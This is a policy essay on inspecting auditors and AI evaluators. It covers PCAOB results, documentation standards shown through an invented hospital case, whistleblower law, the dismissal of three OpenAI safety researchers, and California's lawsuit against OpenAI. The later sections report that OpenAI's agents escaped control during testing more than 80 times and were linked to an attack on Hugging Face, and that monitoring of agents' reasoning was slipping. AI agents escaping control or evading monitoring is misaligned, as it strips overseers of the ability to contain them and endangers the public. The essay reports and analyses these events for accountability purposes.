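The fall to 8 per cent has started an argument about who checks the PCAOB. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. Ernst & Young's rate had been 37 per cent two years before. The writer used an AI model to calculate that chance alone would produce the firm's latest improvement once in 6,000 times, and checked the result himself. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't show whether audits improved, inspections became easier, or inspectors chose different audits.

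He suspects that inspections have become easier, though he admits this is speculative. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. Firms can contest a draft finding before the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the law keeps both steps secret.

Audit firms prefer the other explanation, that audits have improved. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* credits the profession's commitment to improvement, though the Center represents the profession. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff found continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms, but those staff work for the body whose inspections are in question. Inspectors still criticised 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage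 Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that regulators around the world found problems in 35 per cent of inspected audits at the six largest networks, up from 34 per cent. That survey counts any finding, so only the direction of the change can be compared with the PCAOB's results.

Someone could settle much of this by reinspecting a sample of the audits, as New York's Comptroller did with the city's 32 companies. The CLS writer proposes a simpler step: companies' audit committees could ask their auditors what changed between the draft inspection report and the published one. The audit firms are allowed to tell them.

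### What a regulator of AI auditors would need

California's planned register of AI auditors will identify who does this work, but to judge how well they do it, a regulator would also need a legal right to open their files. An auditor's file may contain evidence that the AI company removed from the published report, and without that right, the company's contract with the auditor could keep an inspector from seeing it.

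It would also need a standard for sufficient evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but found the company's survey too weak to support the claim, a verdict much like a Part I.A finding. But PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with written standards that auditors already know, while METR had to rely on its own view of what makes a good survey. Another evaluator might have accepted the survey.

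An inspector can recheck a company's invoices years later, but an AI model may be out of service by then. To repeat an evaluation, the inspector would need the same version of the model, the test questions, the settings and the software that connected the model to its tools. The regulator would have to require developers to keep old versions available.

The small number of reviews is another obstacle. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025. If an AI evaluator completed five reviews in a year and an inspector faulted one, its fault rate would be 20 per cent, and if the inspector changed his or her mind about a single review, the rate would double or fall to zero. For some years the regulator would do better to publish its criticisms of each review than to rank evaluators by a percentage.

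It could copy one of the PCAOB's penalties almost unchanged. The PCAOB at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret, then publishes them if the firm hasn't dealt with them within twelve months. It did this on September 1 for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives a firm a reason to fix a problem, and the secrecy does the public little harm if the firm fixes it.

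The law could fund the regulator through a levy on AI developers, but that may not be enough to keep it independent. The PCAOB is funded by a levy too, and the SEC still replaced its board. Fixed terms and a requirement to give reasons for removing a member would help, as would a rule against inspectors inspecting evaluators and companies they used to work for.

### What the file must contain

An inspector can't judge a review that wasn't documented. The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation therefore requires a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it had and what it concluded. The file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. It must also record disagreements within the team over important matters and how the team resolved them. Firms keep these files for seven years. Once a file is closed, nobody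 may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds to it must record their name, the date and the reason.

An answer to an oversight question needs a similar but much shorter record. Suppose the invented hospital's board asked in March what share of patients with sepsis the alert had missed in February, and the head of clinical informatics replied 5 of 30, or 16.7 per cent. She has since left, and in September the auditors discover that her figure omitted weekends. The record would let them reconstruct how the error happened.

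| Part of the record | What the hospital kept | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The board's wording and date | Whether the answer covered what the board asked |
| Respondent | The head, who signed; the analyst, who counted | Whom to question about what |
| Evidence | The database query, the list of 30 patients, the alert's version | Whether the figure can be reproduced |
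| Reviewer | The risk manager, who re-read 10 of the 30 files | Which errors her check could have caught |
| Disagreement | The analyst's note that 30 patients seemed few | What the head had reason to suspect |
| Decision | The board kept the alert on, up to a limit of one missed case in four | What depended on the answer |

The auditors find 12 more patients who developed sepsis at weekends, 6 of whom the alert missed. The true miss rate was 11 of 42, or 26.2 per cent, which was above the limit, so the hospital should have switched the alert off in March.

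The record also shows that the risk manager's check failed because she drew her ten files from the analyst's list, and she could not tell from those files that other patients were missing from it. If she had drawn ten from all 42 patients with sepsis in the hospital's records, she would have had a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one weekend patient and noticing the gap.

### Honest error, negligence or a false statement

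The auditors can't tell from the wrong figure alone what its author was thinking, so they have to establish what she knew when she signed and what she could reasonably have found out.

Her error was honest if she took the care a competent person would take and still got the answer wrong. Perhaps her query asked for all seven days, but an update had made the hospital's software drop weekend records without warning. The auditors can check this by rerunning the saved query on a copy of the old system. If the error was honest, they would also expect the total to have looked normal, and the analyst's note counts against her on that point.

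If she didn't know about the gap but should have, she was negligent. She had a note that 30 patients seemed few, a spreadsheet with no Saturdays in its date column, and a week to look. But people who know about a mistake easily overestimate how obvious it was. To correct for this, the auditors could give the March file to three clinical informatics heads from other hospitals, without mentioning weekends, and ask whether they would sign. If all three ask about the missing days, she probably should have too, but if none does, it would be unfair to call her careless.

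She made a false statement if she knew the figure was wrong or misleading and presented it as correct. Suppose the database log shows that she ran the query for the whole month on March 4, got 11 of 42, and ran it again the next day without weekends. That looks bad, but she might have believed that the weekend records contained duplicates. The auditors can check whether they did, and whether she also left weekends out in months when including them would have improved the result. If she left them out only when that improved the result, that is strong evidence of intent.

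A fourth possibility falls between negligence and lying. If she wrote "I have checked the figures against the records for every day in February" without opening the records, her statement about the check was false, even if she believed the figure was correct.

The hospital should switch off the alert in all of these cases, because the danger it poses to patients doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The consequences for the head should depend on why the answer was wrong. After an honest error, the hospital needs to repair the software and correct the figure publicly. The head might lose the right to sign alone if she was negligent, and she should lose her job and possibly her medical licence if she lied. If the hospital punished all three equally, the next person to discover a gap in his own figures would have good reason to hide it.

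### Employees who speak

If the head told the analyst in the corridor to leave the weekends out, the record won't show it, and the analyst may be the only other person who knows. Employees are therefore a check on both respondents and reviewers, but only if they can speak without losing their jobs. In August 2001, Enron vice president Sherron Watkins warned the chairman about the company's accounts. Within days, a lawyer advising Enron wrote that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

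In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed AI safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

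Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it. All three feared that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

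OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once and that the matter went beyond contact with an outside group. It also agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, including continued work with outside researchers.

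Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the three can't disprove an accusation whose details they say they never received. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but those commentators had no access to the investigation either. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, which counts against that prediction but doesn't explain the dismissals. OpenAI could have allowed a fair judgement without publishing anything secret by giving a written reason and the supporting evidence to the three and to someone outside management.

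### Which disclosures the law protects

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some employees of the largest AI developers since January 2026. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the three. Their employer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's requirements, and they report this to one of the following:

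- the state's attorney general
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over them
- a colleague covered by the law who has authority to investigate or correct the problem

Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report suspected violations of law to a public agency or a superior.

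Private evaluators are not on SB 53's list. Korbak's warnings to OpenAI's managers might be protected if they met the law's test of danger, but his conversations with METR were probably not, even though they were part of his job. An employee who tells METR about a gap in the company's monitoring therefore takes a greater risk than one who tells the attorney general, although METR may understand the gap better. Legislators could add certified evaluators to the list. Companies would object that this could leak secrets, so the protection might cover only safety information given to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

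The EU's AI Act extends the general directive on whistleblowers to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects people who report inside their organisation or to an authority, and in some circumstances those who go public, for instance because of an imminent danger. If the invented hospital were in the EU, its analyst could report under the directive that the alert's provider had broken the Act, as long as he had reasonable grounds to believe it.

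### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and other incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

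OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, and would continue to do so.

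California's legal claims are that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. For the first claim, the state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. So an honest belief that the test environment was secure would be a weaker defence here than it would be for the head of clinical informatics before her board.

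IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but counting misled customers could make the total much higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it tests models would probably matter more. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes wrote, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published the following week, mentioned no further step.

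OpenAI faces other suits, mostly about its products. On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued it in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They alleged that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

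California's complaint includes the figure of 80 because OpenAI reported it. The state considers OpenAI's disclosures far too thin, but a company that had never counted would have had no number to report. If honest counts mainly supply evidence for lawsuits, companies will be tempted to count less. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually waiving the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days. Crimes and deliberate violations are not protected. A similar rule for AI companies could reduce the penalty for each loss of control that a company promptly reports. It should not excuse false assurances to the public, which are the other half of what California alleges.

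The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch. The office says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. An OpenAI safety employee who responds would be writing to the attorney general, who is on SB 53's list.
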